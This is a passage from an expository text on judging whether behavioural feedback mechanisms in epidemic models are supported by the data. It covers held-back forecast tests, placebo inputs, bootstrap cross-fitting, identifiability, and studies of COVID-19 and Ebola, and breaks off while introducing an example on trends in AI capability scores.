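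Choosing between a full-sample test and a held-back test is harder when behavior changes over time. Suppose people responded strongly to deaths in the first wave and hardly at all in the third. A full-sample test could correctly detect a response, while a held-back test on the third wave could find nothing. Inoue and Kilian count this as a weakness of held-back tests, since the response did exist. But the held-back result is more useful for forecasting the fourth wave. Changing conditions are one of Giacomini and White's main reasons for testing forecasts directly, and Inoue and Kilian accept that held-back tests suit some real-time forecasting problems.

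In the earlier example of 20 weeks of deaths, a forecaster who wants to know whether ζ is above zero should start with the full-sample likelihood-ratio test if the error model is sound, because nine overlapping forecasts are a poor substitute. But a forecaster choosing which model to use still needs the forecast comparison, because the model that fits the full sample better can forecast worse, as in Gozzi and colleagues' Chicago results. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both kinds of result, and warn that when a model fits the earlier data poorly but forecasts the held-back data well, the good forecasts are more likely to be luck.

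### What to report

Readers can't judge from a p-value alone whether a difference is large enough to matter. The report should give the average difference in the units of the score and as a percentage, with an uncertainty interval that accounts for overlapping forecasts and for forecasts of the same epidemic. It should also give the number of separate waves or outbreaks, which is usually far smaller than the number of forecasts. It should state how many model variants and test periods the forecaster tried, including abandoned ones.

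The forecaster could write: "Over nine weekly origins in one wave, the behavioural model's WIS two weeks ahead was 15% lower than that of persistence (95% interval from 36% lower to 6% higher). We tried one feedback rule and one test period." The interval assumes that the average score of persistence is fixed, and it covers uncertainty within that wave only. If the forecaster had tried five rules and reported the best, they would need to say so and give an interval or p-value that accounts for the search.

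For a nested comparison, the forecaster should report both the raw and the adjusted difference, which are −0.1 and +0.4 in the Clark–West example. A reader who sees only the adjusted figure could easily conclude that the behavioural model forecast better.

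## Tracing the improvement to the added mechanism

Suppose the behavioural model forecasts better than the baseline by more than chance can explain. It may do so because people respond to deaths, or only because the feedback rule lets transmission vary. To find out which, a forecaster can remove the rule, replace it with something equally flexible, or test its predictions about behaviour.

### Removing the mechanism

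Ablation means removing one component from a model and refitting the rest. If the forecasts are just as good without the response to deaths, the response added nothing measurable at that horizon. If they get worse, as they did when Rahmandad and colleagues removed behaviour from their SEIRb model, the cause is unclear, because ablation removes both the mechanism and the flexibility it gave the model.

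Omori, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility*, ran a comparison of this kind on daily COVID-19 cases from seven regions in 2020. Their full model multiplies transmission by factors for humidity, government policy and behaviour. The behavioural factor is

1 − p·Jⁿ/(Kⁿ + Jⁿ)

where J is the number of cases reported τ days earlier, p is the largest possible reduction and n determines how abruptly people respond. K is the number of cases at which the reduction reaches half its maximum. It rises with cumulative cases, to represent people getting used to the epidemic. In every region the full model had a lower AIC and BIC than a version without the behavioural factor, and than a model driven by Google's mobility data.

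Omori and colleagues conclude that these behavioural mechanisms are "not statistical artifacts but fundamental epidemiological forces". Their comparison is too weak to support that. The behavioural factor adds five parameters, which carry a penalty of 10 points on AIC and about 28 on BIC for 294 days of data. But they assume Poisson scatter, so the typical deviation on a day with 5,000 expected cases is only about 71 cases, or 1.4%. Weekend reporting alone can easily cause more than that. Under such a narrow error model, almost any five parameters that bring the curve closer to the data could improve the score by far more than 28 points. The full model has ten fitted parameters, while its rivals have five and three, so neither rival had similar flexibility to fit the data.

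Refitting after an ablation can also hide part of the removed mechanism's effect, because the other parameters compensate and the ablation measures only the loss that remains. When Omori and colleagues removed the behavioural factor, the estimated delay between a policy and its effect shrank to about zero, because the policy factor had to account for falls in transmission that had started earlier.

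### A flexible rival in 150 simulated epidemics

A better rival can bend as freely as the behavioural model but has no link between transmission and the state of the epidemic. *Bayesian Modeling of Dynamic Behavioral Change During an Epidemic* includes one in a simulation study. In its behavioural models, the transmission rate is

β·(1 − a)

where a is the population's "alarm", a number between 0 and 1. It depends on x, the average number of new cases a day over the past 30 days. The researchers generated epidemics with three response rules:

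- Power: a = 1 − (1 − x/N)^(1/k), which rises gradually with cases. N is the population, and a smaller k means a faster rise.
- Threshold: a is zero until x passes a critical level, then jumps to a fixed value.
- Hill: a = A/(1 + (x₀/x)^ν), which can follow an S-shaped curve up to a maximum of A.

For each rule, they simulated 50 epidemics in a population of one million, starting with five infectious people. Each epidemic lasted 100 days, with one clear peak in the first 50 days and at least one more afterwards. They fitted five models to the first 50 days. One used the true rule, and two let the alarm be a flexible function of recent cases, either a spline (a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces) or a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over smooth curves). The fourth held transmission constant. The fifth, the flexible rival, used a spline to let transmission follow any smooth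 path over time, regardless of case numbers.

| Rule that generated the epidemics | WAIC chose the true rule | Mean WAIC, true rule | Mean WAIC, spline over cases | Mean WAIC, spline over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 92% | 369.6 | 371.4 | 375.3 |
| Threshold | 96% | 333.2 | 484.4 | 720.6 |
| Hill | 82% | 358.6 | 360.3 | 375.4 |

The true rule had the lowest, and therefore best, WAIC in 135 of the 150 epidemics, and one of the two flexible alarms did in 14. The flexible curve over time had the lowest WAIC in the remaining epidemic, a Hill epidemic, and constant transmission never did.

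The last two columns are the most useful for separating the effect of the mechanism from that of flexibility, because both models use splines but differ in what the spline depends on. As an epidemic rises and falls, the 30-day average of cases passes through the same values twice. A spline over cases must give the same transmission rate both times, while a spline over time can give two different rates. The spline over cases therefore rules out many histories that the spline over time allows. When the epidemics met that restriction, the restricted model had the better average score.

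The true model's advantage over the flexible curve depended heavily on the rule. It averaged less than 6 points with the gradual power rule but was almost 400 points in the threshold epidemics. The larger lead arose partly because a smooth curve has difficulty following a sudden jump, so it would probably shrink against a comparison model that allowed jumps.

### Why the flexible curve gave no forecast

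The researchers tested forecasts on days 51 to 100 but left out the flexible curve because it has no obvious way of continuing past day 50. Its parameters describe transmission on the days in the data but not what would make transmission change.

The earlier example of a response to deaths shows the difference. With β0 = 0.5 and ζ = 0.05, 32 deaths a day bring the transmission rate down to about 0.10. A flexible curve fitted to the same weeks would also estimate about 0.10. If deaths then fall to 16 a day, the behavioural model predicts that the transmission rate will rise to 0.22, enough for each case to infect about two others while nearly everyone is susceptible. The flexible curve gives no prediction until the forecaster adds an assumption, such as holding the last value, which would keep the rate at 0.10 and miss the next wave.

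A mechanism is therefore useful in a forecast when it determines how transmission will change next. In the simulations, the behavioural models predicted the timing and size of later waves. The spline and Gaussian process alarms did nearly as well as the true rule, except that they smoothed the sharp peaks of the threshold epidemics. The constant model averaged transmission over the first 50 days, before and after people became alarmed, so it predicted steady growth that was slower than the early growth.

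The behavioural models' prediction intervals also stayed fairly narrow as the horizon grew, because the feedback limits how far an epidemic can grow or shrink. That precision is justified only if people keep responding in the same way, as they always did in these simulations.

The study found that the behavioural models forecast better than constant transmission, but it did not test them against a flexible curve extended by a simple rule, such as holding its last value or letting it drift randomly from there. Its forecasts therefore don't show that the behavioural models would beat such a curve.

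### Ebola in 1995 and COVID-19 in New York

The same study fitted its models to the 1995 Ebola outbreak around Kikwit, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Of 316 known infections, 291 had a recorded date of first symptoms. Doctors identified the virus on 9 May, and control measures began at once. One of the rival models held transmission constant until that date and then let it decay exponentially.

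All five behavioural models had a lower WAIC than the flexible curve, the model with the fixed date and the model with constant transmission. The threshold rule was best, and it put the jump in alarm at around 100 cumulative cases, which the outbreak reached on 2 May. The estimated number of new infections per case fell below one on 30 April, more than a week before the control measures.

The researchers then simulated the outbreak from its start with each fitted model. The threshold model produced 235 infections on average, the flexible curve 471 and the fixed-date model 116. The threshold model came closest to the true figure of 316, but these results are not forecasts, because the models were fitted to data from the whole outbreak.

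This is weaker evidence that people responded to cases than it appears. For Ebola, the researchers made alarm depend on cumulative cases, which can't fall. Within one outbreak, a threshold on cumulative cases is therefore equivalent to a single drop in transmission on an unknown date. A model that estimated this date and included no behavioural response would fit these data equally well. The rival model did worse partly because its date was fixed at 9 May. The analysis supports an early fall in transmission but doesn't identify the cause.

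For COVID-19 in New York City, the flexible curve had the best WAIC in both waves:

| Model | WAIC, March–June 2020 | WAIC, October 2020–May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible curve over time | 1,089.8 | 2,865.7 |
| Best behavioural model | 1,092.9 | 3,025.9 |
| Constant transmission | 2,264.0 | 3,102.8 |

In the first wave, the flexible curve and the best behavioural model were practically tied. The behavioural model used a 60-day average of cases, which keeps rising for weeks after daily cases peak. Over a single wave of three and a half months, such an average roughly tracks elapsed time, so the tie is weak evidence about whether people were watching case numbers.

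In the second wave, the flexible curve led by 160 points, and one behavioural model did slightly worse than constant transmission. The best behavioural model was a Gaussian process in which alarm did not always rise with cases. That helped it fit both a large winter peak and a smaller one in spring, but the model was not supposed to represent people becoming less alarmed as cases increase.

The flexible curve had the best WAIC, but it matched the data poorly when the researchers used it to simulate the first wave from the beginning. They suggest this happened because WAIC weights every day equally, whereas a simulated epidemic depends strongly on transmission in the first few days. Forecasters should therefore run each fitted model forward from the start as well as compare scores.

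### Placebo mechanisms

A placebo mechanism has the same equation and the same number of parameters as the real one, but its input should be irrelevant. The forecaster replaces deaths in the feedback rule with another series m(t):

β(t) = β0·exp(−ζ·m(t))

The replacement might be deaths in a distant state whose wave came at a different time, the state's own deaths shifted by many weeks, or the week number. The forecaster refits every parameter for each version and rescales each series to the same average, so that one prior for ζ suits them all.

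The real mechanism must get its input in the same way as the placebo. The original behavioural model calculates deaths from its own equations, while a placebo series comes from outside the model. A fair test therefore also feeds the rule from outside, using the state's recorded deaths.

In the 20-week example, a response to deaths raised the log-likelihood by 3.5. Suppose it raises it by the same amount with recorded deaths. Here are two invented sets of placebo results:

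| Series in the feedback rule | Gain in log-likelihood, first case | Gain in log-likelihood, second case |
|---|---|---|
| The state's own deaths | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Own deaths, shifted by ten weeks | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Deaths in a distant state | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Week number | 0.9 | 3.7 |

In the first case, the gain depends on having the right deaths at the right time. In the second, nearly any series that makes transmission curve downwards would produce a similar gain, so the forecaster has no grounds for attributing it to a response to deaths. With 19 other states as placebos, the forecaster can also rank the results. If the state's own deaths were no more relevant than the others, they would rank first out of 20 about 5% of the time.

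Some placebos are more relevant than they look. People in Connecticut may well have reacted to deaths in New York, so a large gain from using New York's deaths would not be evidence against a behavioural response. Shifting the deaths by two or three weeks is also a poor placebo, because people might respond with that delay.

Passing the test isn't conclusive either, because a state's deaths depend on its own transmission. Suppose schools close on a fixed date and transmission falls. Deaths keep rising for a few weeks and then peak, so high deaths coincide with low transmission even if nobody reacts to them. Deaths elsewhere aren't linked to the state's transmission in this way, so the state's own series can outperform them for that reason alone. To measure this advantage, the forecaster can simulate outbreaks in which transmission falls on a fixed date and run the placebo test on them.

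In *Cumulated burden of Covid-19 in Spain from a Bayesian perspective* (2020), infections appeared to fall as the average temperature rose. This effect disappeared when the researchers replaced their measure of government interventions with a simple time index. Their data ran from the end of January to the start of June, when temperatures rise anyway, and they concluded that temperature was probably a confounder.

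*Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections* (Ward, Deardon and Schmidt, 2026) lets alarm depend on both reported cases and deaths. In Miami's second wave, adding deaths to an alarm based on cases lowered WAIC from 2,154.9 to 1,645.1. Cases climbed rapidly from June, while deaths stayed fairly stable until mid-July, and cases fell only after deaths rose. People may have reacted to the deaths, but deaths follow cases with a delay, so cases from a few weeks earlier might fit just as well, as might any other event in mid-July. Fitting the same model with delayed cases as a placebo in place of deaths would show how much of the 510-point gain is specific to deaths.

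### Predicting behaviour that the model never used

A behavioural model fitted only to deaths also makes predictions about behaviour. With ζ = 0.05, and if all the reduction in transmission comes from fewer contacts, people should have 39% fewer contacts than normal at 10 deaths a day and 92% fewer at 50. The forecaster can compare these figures with contact surveys or phone records that weren't used in the fitting. A flexible curve can't be tested this way because it doesn't specify why transmission changed.

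If contacts fall when the model predicts, and by about as much, this supports the mechanism in a way that a better fit could not. But governments impose restrictions when deaths are high, so the fall may not be voluntary. The days before an order takes effect are therefore the most informative.

A mismatch is harder to interpret. Omori and colleagues found that their inferred reduction in transmission matched Google's mobility data during the first restrictions. Later, mobility rose towards normal but the inferred reduction stayed large. They attribute the gap to masks, ventilation and distancing, which phones can't record. That is plausible, but if we count a match as support for the model and explain away a mismatch by citing masks, mobility data can never count against it. Surveys of mask use in the same regions could test the explanation. If mask use didn't rise as mobility recovered,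 that would be evidence against the model.

Mobility data can be misleading. In Gauteng, for example, movement fell while the epidemic was still growing. Gozzi and colleagues compared week-to-week changes in estimated transmission between their mobility model and their two feedback models. The changes were generally correlated, but in Gauteng the mobility model's estimates did not correlate significantly with those of either feedback model. Agreement between the models provides only limited support, because all three were fitted to the same deaths.

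The choice of behavioural data matters too. *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024* points out that an index of the strictness of government rules measures what governments intended, while contact surveys and mobility data are closer to what people did. Of the 48 models in the review with a behavioural component, 16 used no behavioural data, and most of those changed the modelled behaviour on policy dates.

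Heinlein and De Domenico (2023), in *Unraveling the role of adapting risk perception during the COVID-19 pandemic*, took a more direct approach and fitted a behavioural rule to mobility data before using it in an epidemic model. Let p be the share of people taking precautions and c the number of reported cases. Their rule is

dp/dt = f₀·(t + 1)^a·c·(1 − p) − g₀·p

The parameter f₀ measures how readily people react to cases, and g₀ measures how quickly they give up precautions. When a is negative, the reaction fades over time. With a = −0.5, for example, the same number of cases has a tenth of its original effect after 99 days.

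They fitted the three parameters separately for each of nine European countries, using the fall in visits to shops and recreation venues from March to December 2020. The rule reproduced the first wave almost exactly and the second less closely. In Germany it missed a further drop in visits after new restrictions on 16 December. A simple response to cases can therefore describe how people moved, but this fit doesn't test whether it can predict movement, because the parameters came from the same mobility data. A stronger test would fix the parameters at these values and use the rule in the epidemic model to forecast deaths, which would add the mechanism without adding a free parameter.

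Heinlein and De Domenico also cite the TELL ME project as a warning. Experts considered the output of its behavioural model realistic, but researchers found that the results differed starkly from survey data.

Surveys give some independent support for the general mechanism. In *Endogenous social distancing and its underappreciated impact on the epidemic curve*, participants in Flusurvey, which tracks flu-like symptoms, reported fewer contacts in weeks when flu-like illness was more common. The decline was clear among healthy participants (p = 0.01) and less certain among ill ones (p = 0.07). School and work holidays in the flu season could explain part of the decline.

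The forecaster can also test the mechanism under new conditions. In *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, Busemeyer and Wang (2000) recommend estimating a model's parameters in one experimental design and testing it in a different one, instead of on a fresh sample from the same design. In an epidemic, this could mean estimating the response in the first wave and keeping it fixed for the second.

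New York's response would probably have failed that test. The estimated alarm reached very high levels at fairly low case counts in the first wave, but rose only slightly at higher counts in the second. *Essays on Behavioral Epidemic Modeling* likewise finds that people's sensitivity to epidemic indicators varied with cumulative deaths, vaccination and signs of fatigue. A failure in the second wave would therefore be evidence that the response wasn't fixed, but much weaker evidence that people didn't respond.

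### Parametric bootstrap cross-fitting

When a behavioural model beats a flexible rival by a few points, the forecaster needs to know how often that would happen if the rival were true. Simulating outbreaks from both models, as in the earlier check on AIC, can answer this. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues set out a full procedure, called parametric bootstrap cross-fitting, in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap* (2004):

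1. Fit both models to the real data and record the difference in fit, for example the difference in AIC.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the real data, with replacement, and fit both models to it. The parameter estimates will differ slightly from those in step 1.
3. Simulate one dataset from each model, using the estimates from step 2.
4. Fit both models to both simulated datasets, and record the difference in fit for each dataset.
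5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 perhaps 1,000 times. This gives one distribution of differences for data from the first model and another for data from the second.
6. See where the real difference falls, and choose the model whose simulated data produce such a difference more often.

Step 2 needs to change for an epidemic, because drawing weeks at random would destroy their order and therefore the epidemic curve. The forecaster can instead draw parameter values from each model's posterior distribution.

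*Multi-model mimicry for model selection according to generalised goodness-of-fit criteria* (McArthur and Humphries, 2019) traces the idea to a 1970 proposal by the statistician Williams, who suggested ten simulated datasets because computers were slow. Williams kept the parameters fixed at their best estimates, so the result depended heavily on those estimates, a problem that the resampling in step 2 addresses. Williams also described two cases in which the forecaster should not choose a winner. If the difference on the real data is unusual under both distributions, neither model may be suitable, and if it is common under both, the data are not enough to distinguish the models.

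Instead of AIC, step 1 could use the difference in WIS over a full set of rolling forecasts, but the forecaster would then have to repeat all those forecasts for every simulated outbreak.

The parameter values used in the simulations can change the strength of the result. In the 20-week example, the likelihood-ratio statistic λ was 7.0. If every behavioural simulation uses the best estimate, ζ = 0.02, the large-sample approximations used earlier make a value close to that about 33 times as common in data from the behavioural model as in data from the baseline. This equals the ratio of the two best-fit likelihoods, so it includes no penalty for flexibility. Letting ζ vary by its estimation error lowers the ratio to about 23. Drawing ζ uniformly from 0 to 0.05, without looking at the data, lowers it to 12.5, which is the Bayes factor under the same prior.

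In *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method*, Schultheis and Naidu (2014) found that the source of the parameters matters in practice. They tested the method on three simple models of how memory fades, in 54 combinations of noise, amount of data, number of simulations and thoroughness of fitting. When they took the parameters from fits to the data, the method seldom did better than choosing the model with the best fit, and often did worse. It controlled for flexibility only when they drew the parameters from preset ranges. Those ranges need to be chosen as carefully as a prior, because absurd values of ζ would again count against the behavioural model.

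Cross-fitting is most useful here when the alternative model is flexible, such as the earlier rule that transmission halves on an unknown date. Suppose the behavioural model's AIC is 3 points lower than the date rule's on the real data. If a difference at least that large, in the same direction, appears in 40% of outbreaks simulated from the date rule, the result is very weak evidence for a response to deaths. The evidence is much stronger if such a difference appears in only 1% of those outbreaks and in most outbreaks simulated from the behavioural model.

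### The limits of recovering a known mechanism

In a parameter recovery study, researchers simulate data with known parameter values, fit the model, and check whether the estimates come close. This is worth doing before analyzing real data, because a method that can't find a mechanism in ideal conditions won't do so in a real epidemic. In the study with 150 simulated epidemics, the models recovered the alarm function very well when they used the right formula. The spline and Gaussian process versions did reasonably well, though they blurred the jump in the threshold rule.

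Recovery can also reveal biases. Ward and colleagues simulated 150 more epidemics in which alarm depended on

α·(average reported cases) + (1 − α)·(average deaths)

with α at 0.85, 0.5 or 0.15. Their fuller model, which tracks hospital patients and deaths, estimated α slightly too high. A simpler SIR model, which took deaths as an outside input, overstated the importance of cases more seriously. Its estimates of transmission late in the epidemic also suffered when α was 0.15.

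Ward and colleagues describe α = 0.5 as giving cases and deaths equal importance, but α multiplies raw counts. If there are 100 reported cases for every death, cases still make up 99% of the sum. This may be one reason the epidemics with α at 0.5 and 0.85 were hard to tell apart. For Montréal's second wave, they estimated α at 0.455 and interpret this as roughly equal contributions from cases and deaths. Because the counts are raw, it could instead mean a response almost entirely to cases. The 95% interval, from 0.023 to 0.972, also covers nearly all possible values of α.

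The stage of the epidemic also matters. *Data-informed parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models* reports that, in simulations, estimates of behavioural parameters were biased early in a pandemic.

Even perfect recovery shows only that a method can detect a mechanism that is present. The researchers programmed people to respond to cases or deaths in all 300 of these simulated epidemics. Pant and colleagues also generated their synthetic outbreaks from behavioural models. Transmission in the 300 epidemics never fell for another reason, such as a school holiday or a lockdown on a fixed date. The 92%, 96% and 82% success rates therefore don't measure how often WAIC would choose a behavioural model when nobody was responding to cases.

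A forecaster can estimate that false-alarm rate by fitting the flexible curve to the real epidemic, simulating new outbreaks in which transmission follows that curve regardless of case numbers, and fitting the behavioural model to the simulated outbreaks. New York is a good candidate for this test because the flexible curve won in both of the city's real waves but in only one of 150 simulated epidemics. This suggests that transmission there depended on more than any of the responses to cases programmed into the simulations.

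## What a single dataset cannot settle

A behavioural model can outperform a constant transmission rate, a flexible curve and a set of placebos, yet still have the wrong mechanism. Several different causes can bend an epidemic curve in the same way, and data from a single wave may not be enough to distinguish them.

### Four explanations for one wave

Suppose deaths in a city rise from January, peak in March and have almost stopped by June. At least four things could have ended the wave:

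| Explanation | Why transmission fell | When transmission should recover |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary caution | People cut their contacts as deaths rose | As deaths fall, at any time of year |
| Government rules | Orders closed schools, shops and workplaces | When the orders end, even if deaths are still high |
| Seasonality | The virus spreads less easily in warm weather | The next autumn, whatever the death count |
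| Unequal susceptibility | The people most likely to catch the disease caught it first | When immunity fades or a new variant evades it |

The explanations differ mainly in the last column, and most of those recoveries would come after June, when the data end.

Two of these explanations can even produce identical curves. Let s be the share of the population that is still susceptible. Suppose people's susceptibility varies, following a gamma distribution (a common skewed distribution for positive quantities) with mean 1 and variance c. The most susceptible people catch the disease first, so the average susceptibility of those who remain falls to sᶜ. The rate at which each infectious person infects others is then

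β0·sᶜ·s

Now suppose that everyone is equally susceptible, but people cut their contacts as total infections rise, which multiplies transmission by sᶜ. The rate is again β0·sᶜ·s. The equations are the same, so both models fit every day of the wave equally well, and no amount of data on infections or deaths from that wave can tell them apart.

With R0 = 3 and c = 2, both models predict that infections peak when about 31% of the population has caught the disease and that the wave ends at 50%. If caution slowed the wave and people now return to their normal contacts, each new case will infect 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 others, and a second wave will follow. If unequal susceptibility slowed it, each new case will infect only 3 × 0.5³ = 0.375 others, and imported infections will die out. If people were instead responding to daily deaths, the two models would no longer match exactly, because people would relax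 while the wave was still declining. In noisy data from one wave, that difference may be too small to detect.

Voluntary caution and government rules can be just as hard to separate. Suppose people respond to deaths with strength ζ₁, and the government also tightens its rules as deaths rise, with strength ζ₂:

β(t) = β0·exp(−(ζ₁ + ζ₂)·δI)

The death counts depend only on the sum of the public's response, ζ₁, and the government's. If the sum is 0.05, then with the values of β0 and γ used earlier, each case infects about one other person when there are 32 deaths a day, however the sum is divided. The division matters once the government lifts its rules. At 32 deaths a day, each case would then infect about 1.4 others if ζ₁ is 0.04, but about 3.6 if ζ₁ is 0.01.

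### Structural and practical identifiability

A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, unlimited data would be consistent with only one value. It is practically identifiable if the limited, noisy data available narrow its value to a useful range. ζ₁ and ζ₂ are not structurally identifiable from deaths, so a longer record of deaths would not help. The forecaster would need a different kind of data, or a period in which the rules changed for some reason other than deaths.

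LeJeune, Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical analysis of simple behavioral epidemic models*, checked structural identifiability for a version of SEIRb, the behavioural model that Rahmandad and colleagues used for their forecasts. In this version people respond to infections instead of deaths, and the transmission rate is

β/(1 + αF)^γ, with dF/dt = (I − F)/τ

Here F is the number of infections people perceive, which lags the true number I by an average of τ days. The parameters α and γ set the strength of the response. LeJeune and colleagues fixed γ at a whole number from 1 to 5 and asked whether a perfect record of the number of infectious people would determine the remaining parameters.

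Data from a single epidemic can determine all the model's parameters if the modeller knows how many people were in each group at the start. Otherwise, the data still determine β, α and the delay, but the latent period (from infection to becoming infectious) and the infectious period can swap values. In this model, a disease with 10 latent days, 5 infectious days and nobody immune at the start produces the same curve as one with 5 latent days, 10 infectious days and half the population already immune. R0 is β times the infectious period, so with β = 0.7 per day it is 3.5 in the first case and 7 in the second. Knowing that the disease is new, and so that nobody was immune at the start, would rule out the second case.

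A parameter can also pass the structural test but fail the practical one. LeJeune and colleagues compared lasting immunity with immunity that fades after an average of 90 days. In models without behavioural responses, the two assumptions gave clearly different epidemics. When the models included people's responses to infections, the two curves were almost indistinguishable at first, and changing the duration of immunity had essentially no effect over nearly a year. Perfect data would still be enough to estimate how long immunity lasts, but a year of real data probably wouldn't. The long-run predictions do differ, because the disease can persist indefinitely only if immunity fades.

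These results assume that the model's equations are correct. They don't rule out another mechanism that produces the same curve.

### How much data behavioural parameters need

Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, measured the practical problem by simulating 100 epidemics with a version of SEIRb in which people respond to deaths. They gave every epidemic the same parameters but different random disturbances to transmission, each of which faded over about 15 days. They then treated three parameters as unknown and tried to recover them by least squares: the basic infectivity, people's sensitivity to deaths, and the time people take to perceive a change in risk.

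They repeated this with the first 60 days of data, with 120 days (just after the first wave) and with 365 days. They also fitted an SEIR model with no behaviour, and fitted SEIRb to a daily record of contacts as well as deaths. Finally, they used each fitted model to project deaths for the following year. The table shows how the projection errors compare with those of SEIRb fitted to 60 days of deaths:

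| Model and data | 60 days | 120 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIRb, deaths only | reference | −36% | −82% |
| SEIRb, deaths and contacts | −8% | −79% | −82% |
| SEIR, deaths only | −11% | +93% | −36% |

SEIRb estimated the infectivity well at every stage. With only 60 days of data, its estimates of the two behavioural parameters were biased and widely scattered, although the model was correct and the death counts had no measurement error. People had not yet reacted much, so the death counts contained little information about how they would react. The estimates improved after the first wave.

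Osi and Ghaffarzadegan varied the delay in people's perception from 20 to 200 days and found that the modeller needed at least one full wave of data each time. A slower reaction makes the wave longer, so the required wait is not a fixed number of days.

The model without behaviour did slightly better than SEIRb at 60 days and estimated infectivity more accurately, probably because it had fewer parameters to estimate. By 120 days, its projection errors were about three times those of SEIRb fitted to the same death data. More data also made its infectivity estimates cluster more tightly around a wrong value, so a modeller who looked only at their spread would have become more confident as the estimates got worse.

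The contact data helped most at 120 days, when adding them to the death data cut the projection error by about two thirds. Even a small sample of contacts from the first wave helped considerably. At 60 days, the contact data improved the behavioural estimates, but these were still far from the truth. By 365 days, the death data contained enough information without the contact data.

In further tests, Osi and Ghaffarzadegan added seasonality, fading immunity or a new variant to the simulated epidemics, and could still recover the behavioural parameters fairly well from a long enough record. This is encouraging, since all three can cause waves of their own. But they knew which mechanisms they had added, while a forecaster facing a real epidemic has to guess and also cope with missing reports.

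In *Behavior and the Transmission of COVID-19*, Andrew Atkeson, Karen Kopecky and Tao Zha (2021) fitted a behavioural model to deaths in many countries and US states. It reproduced the main features of how quickly deaths grew and shrank in 2020. But when they estimated people's response from the early phase of the epidemic, the model could match the deaths only with very large additional shifts in transmission, between regions and over time within a region. These shifts, which they call wedges, change transmission even when the level of infection stays the same. Government rules, weather, masks and fatigue could all contribute to them.

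A modeller who can choose a new wedge for every period can match almost any record of deaths, so a close fit with wedges is not evidence for the behavioural response. The size of the wedges is more informative, because large wedges mean that the estimated response leaves much of the change in transmission unexplained.

### One wave is one event

An epidemic wave recorded daily for 120 days provides 120 death counts, but only one rise, one peak and one fall. The daily counts help measure how far transmission fell, but they help much less in working out why, because any cause that happened to coincide with the wave fits all 120 days.

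If people respond to deaths, transmission should recover after deaths decline. Suppose unrelated causes would produce the same pattern half the time. Seeing the pattern in one wave then gives a p-value of 0.5, and lowering that to 0.03 takes five independent waves that all show it. Counting deaths hourly would not change these p-values.

Data from neighbouring places add less information than the number of places suggests, as do forecast scores from many states. Adding Connecticut to New York makes the estimated fall in transmission in spring 2020 more precise, but warmer weather, lockdown and fear coincided in both states. A southern hemisphere city whose wave ended in midwinter would do more to separate the effect of caution from that of the season than ten more states in the American north-east.

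### How a test period becomes fitting data

A forecaster who revises a model after seeing its score on the second wave can no longer use that wave as an independent test. The problem is similar to the leakage from choosing between feedback rules.

The resulting bias can be as large as the effect under study. In the earlier example with nine forecast origins, the behavioural model's average weighted interval score (WIS) was 3 points better than persistence's, with a standard error of about 1.8. Suppose a forecaster tries ten rules that are all as good as persistence, and their score differences from persistence vary independently with that same standard error. On average, the best-scoring rule will appear better than persistence by 1.5 standard errors, or about 2.8 points, even though its expected advantage on a new wave is zero. The bias would be smaller if the rules were similar to each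 other.

Researchers can also reuse a test period without running any rejected models themselves, by choosing a model that is already known to have forecast that period well. LeJeune and colleagues chose to analyse SEIRb partly because of its record in forecasting US COVID-19 deaths, and checked their versions against COVID-19 data from US states. Their mathematical results don't depend on this choice, but the good fit isn't independent evidence for the mechanism, because they chose it partly for its performance on much the same epidemic.

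One precaution is to keep one wave or one region out of all model development and score the models on it only once. This is hardly possible any more for COVID-19, because modellers already know how the pandemic unfolded.

### When a good fit is persuasive

Roberts and Pashler (2000) discuss a more general version of this problem in psychology in *How persuasive is a good fit?* They argue that it is a mistake to believe a theory with free parameters just because it closely fits data. A reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and whether any of them was likely to occur. If the theory could have fitted every plausible result, the fit is no reason to believe it.

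Suppose, as an invented example, that deaths four weeks after a peak are at 60% of their peak level. Before seeing this, a forecaster with no theory would have considered every value from 5% to 100% equally probable. Depending on its parameters, the behavioural model could have produced anything from 10% to 95%, with each value equally probable. The result raises the odds in favour of the model by a factor of only 95/85, or about 1.1, however closely the fitted curve passes through the data.

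If contact surveys had already fixed the strength of the response, so that the model predicted between 55% and 65%, the same result would raise the odds by a factor of 95/10, or 9.5. That figure assumes accurate death counts. If late reports mean the true value could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, the factor drops to about 1.6.

Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe answered in 2002 with *Theory Development Should Begin (But Not End) With Good Empirical Fits*. As the title indicates, they defend a good fit as a starting point for a theory. This is compatible with using fit to discard bad models, since a behavioural model that can't reproduce the first wave is hardly worth testing on the second. But their defence doesn't support the stronger claim that a good fit confirms the mechanism. Roberts later wrote in *Thorstein Veblen and Experimental Psychology*, on Science 2.0, that psychologists were still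 using good fits to support theories.

When a theory's risky prediction fails, the failure doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Robinson, Williams and colleagues, in *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, give the example of a theory that coffee makes people alert. If people do worse at a computer game after drinking coffee, a defender can reply that the game is a poor measure of alertness. Omori and colleagues make the same kind of reply when they point out that phone records don't measure mask use. Such a reply may be right, but it is much more convincing if the modeller named the weakness in the data before seeing the result.

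The blog post *Ok I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl and* (2026) doubts that social scientists should copy physics, on the grounds that even the strongest models of human behaviour are gross oversimplifications that nobody expects to fit reality. Any equation in which a whole state reacts to yesterday's deaths is such an oversimplification. Rejecting it because it is not exactly true would be pointless, so the forecaster has to decide which of its predictions matter, for instance that transmission rises again when deaths fall.

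### One slope or two in AI progress

An example from another field shows how new data can answer one question and leave another open. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI systems into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. It compares how one straight line and two connected lines of different slopes fit those records.

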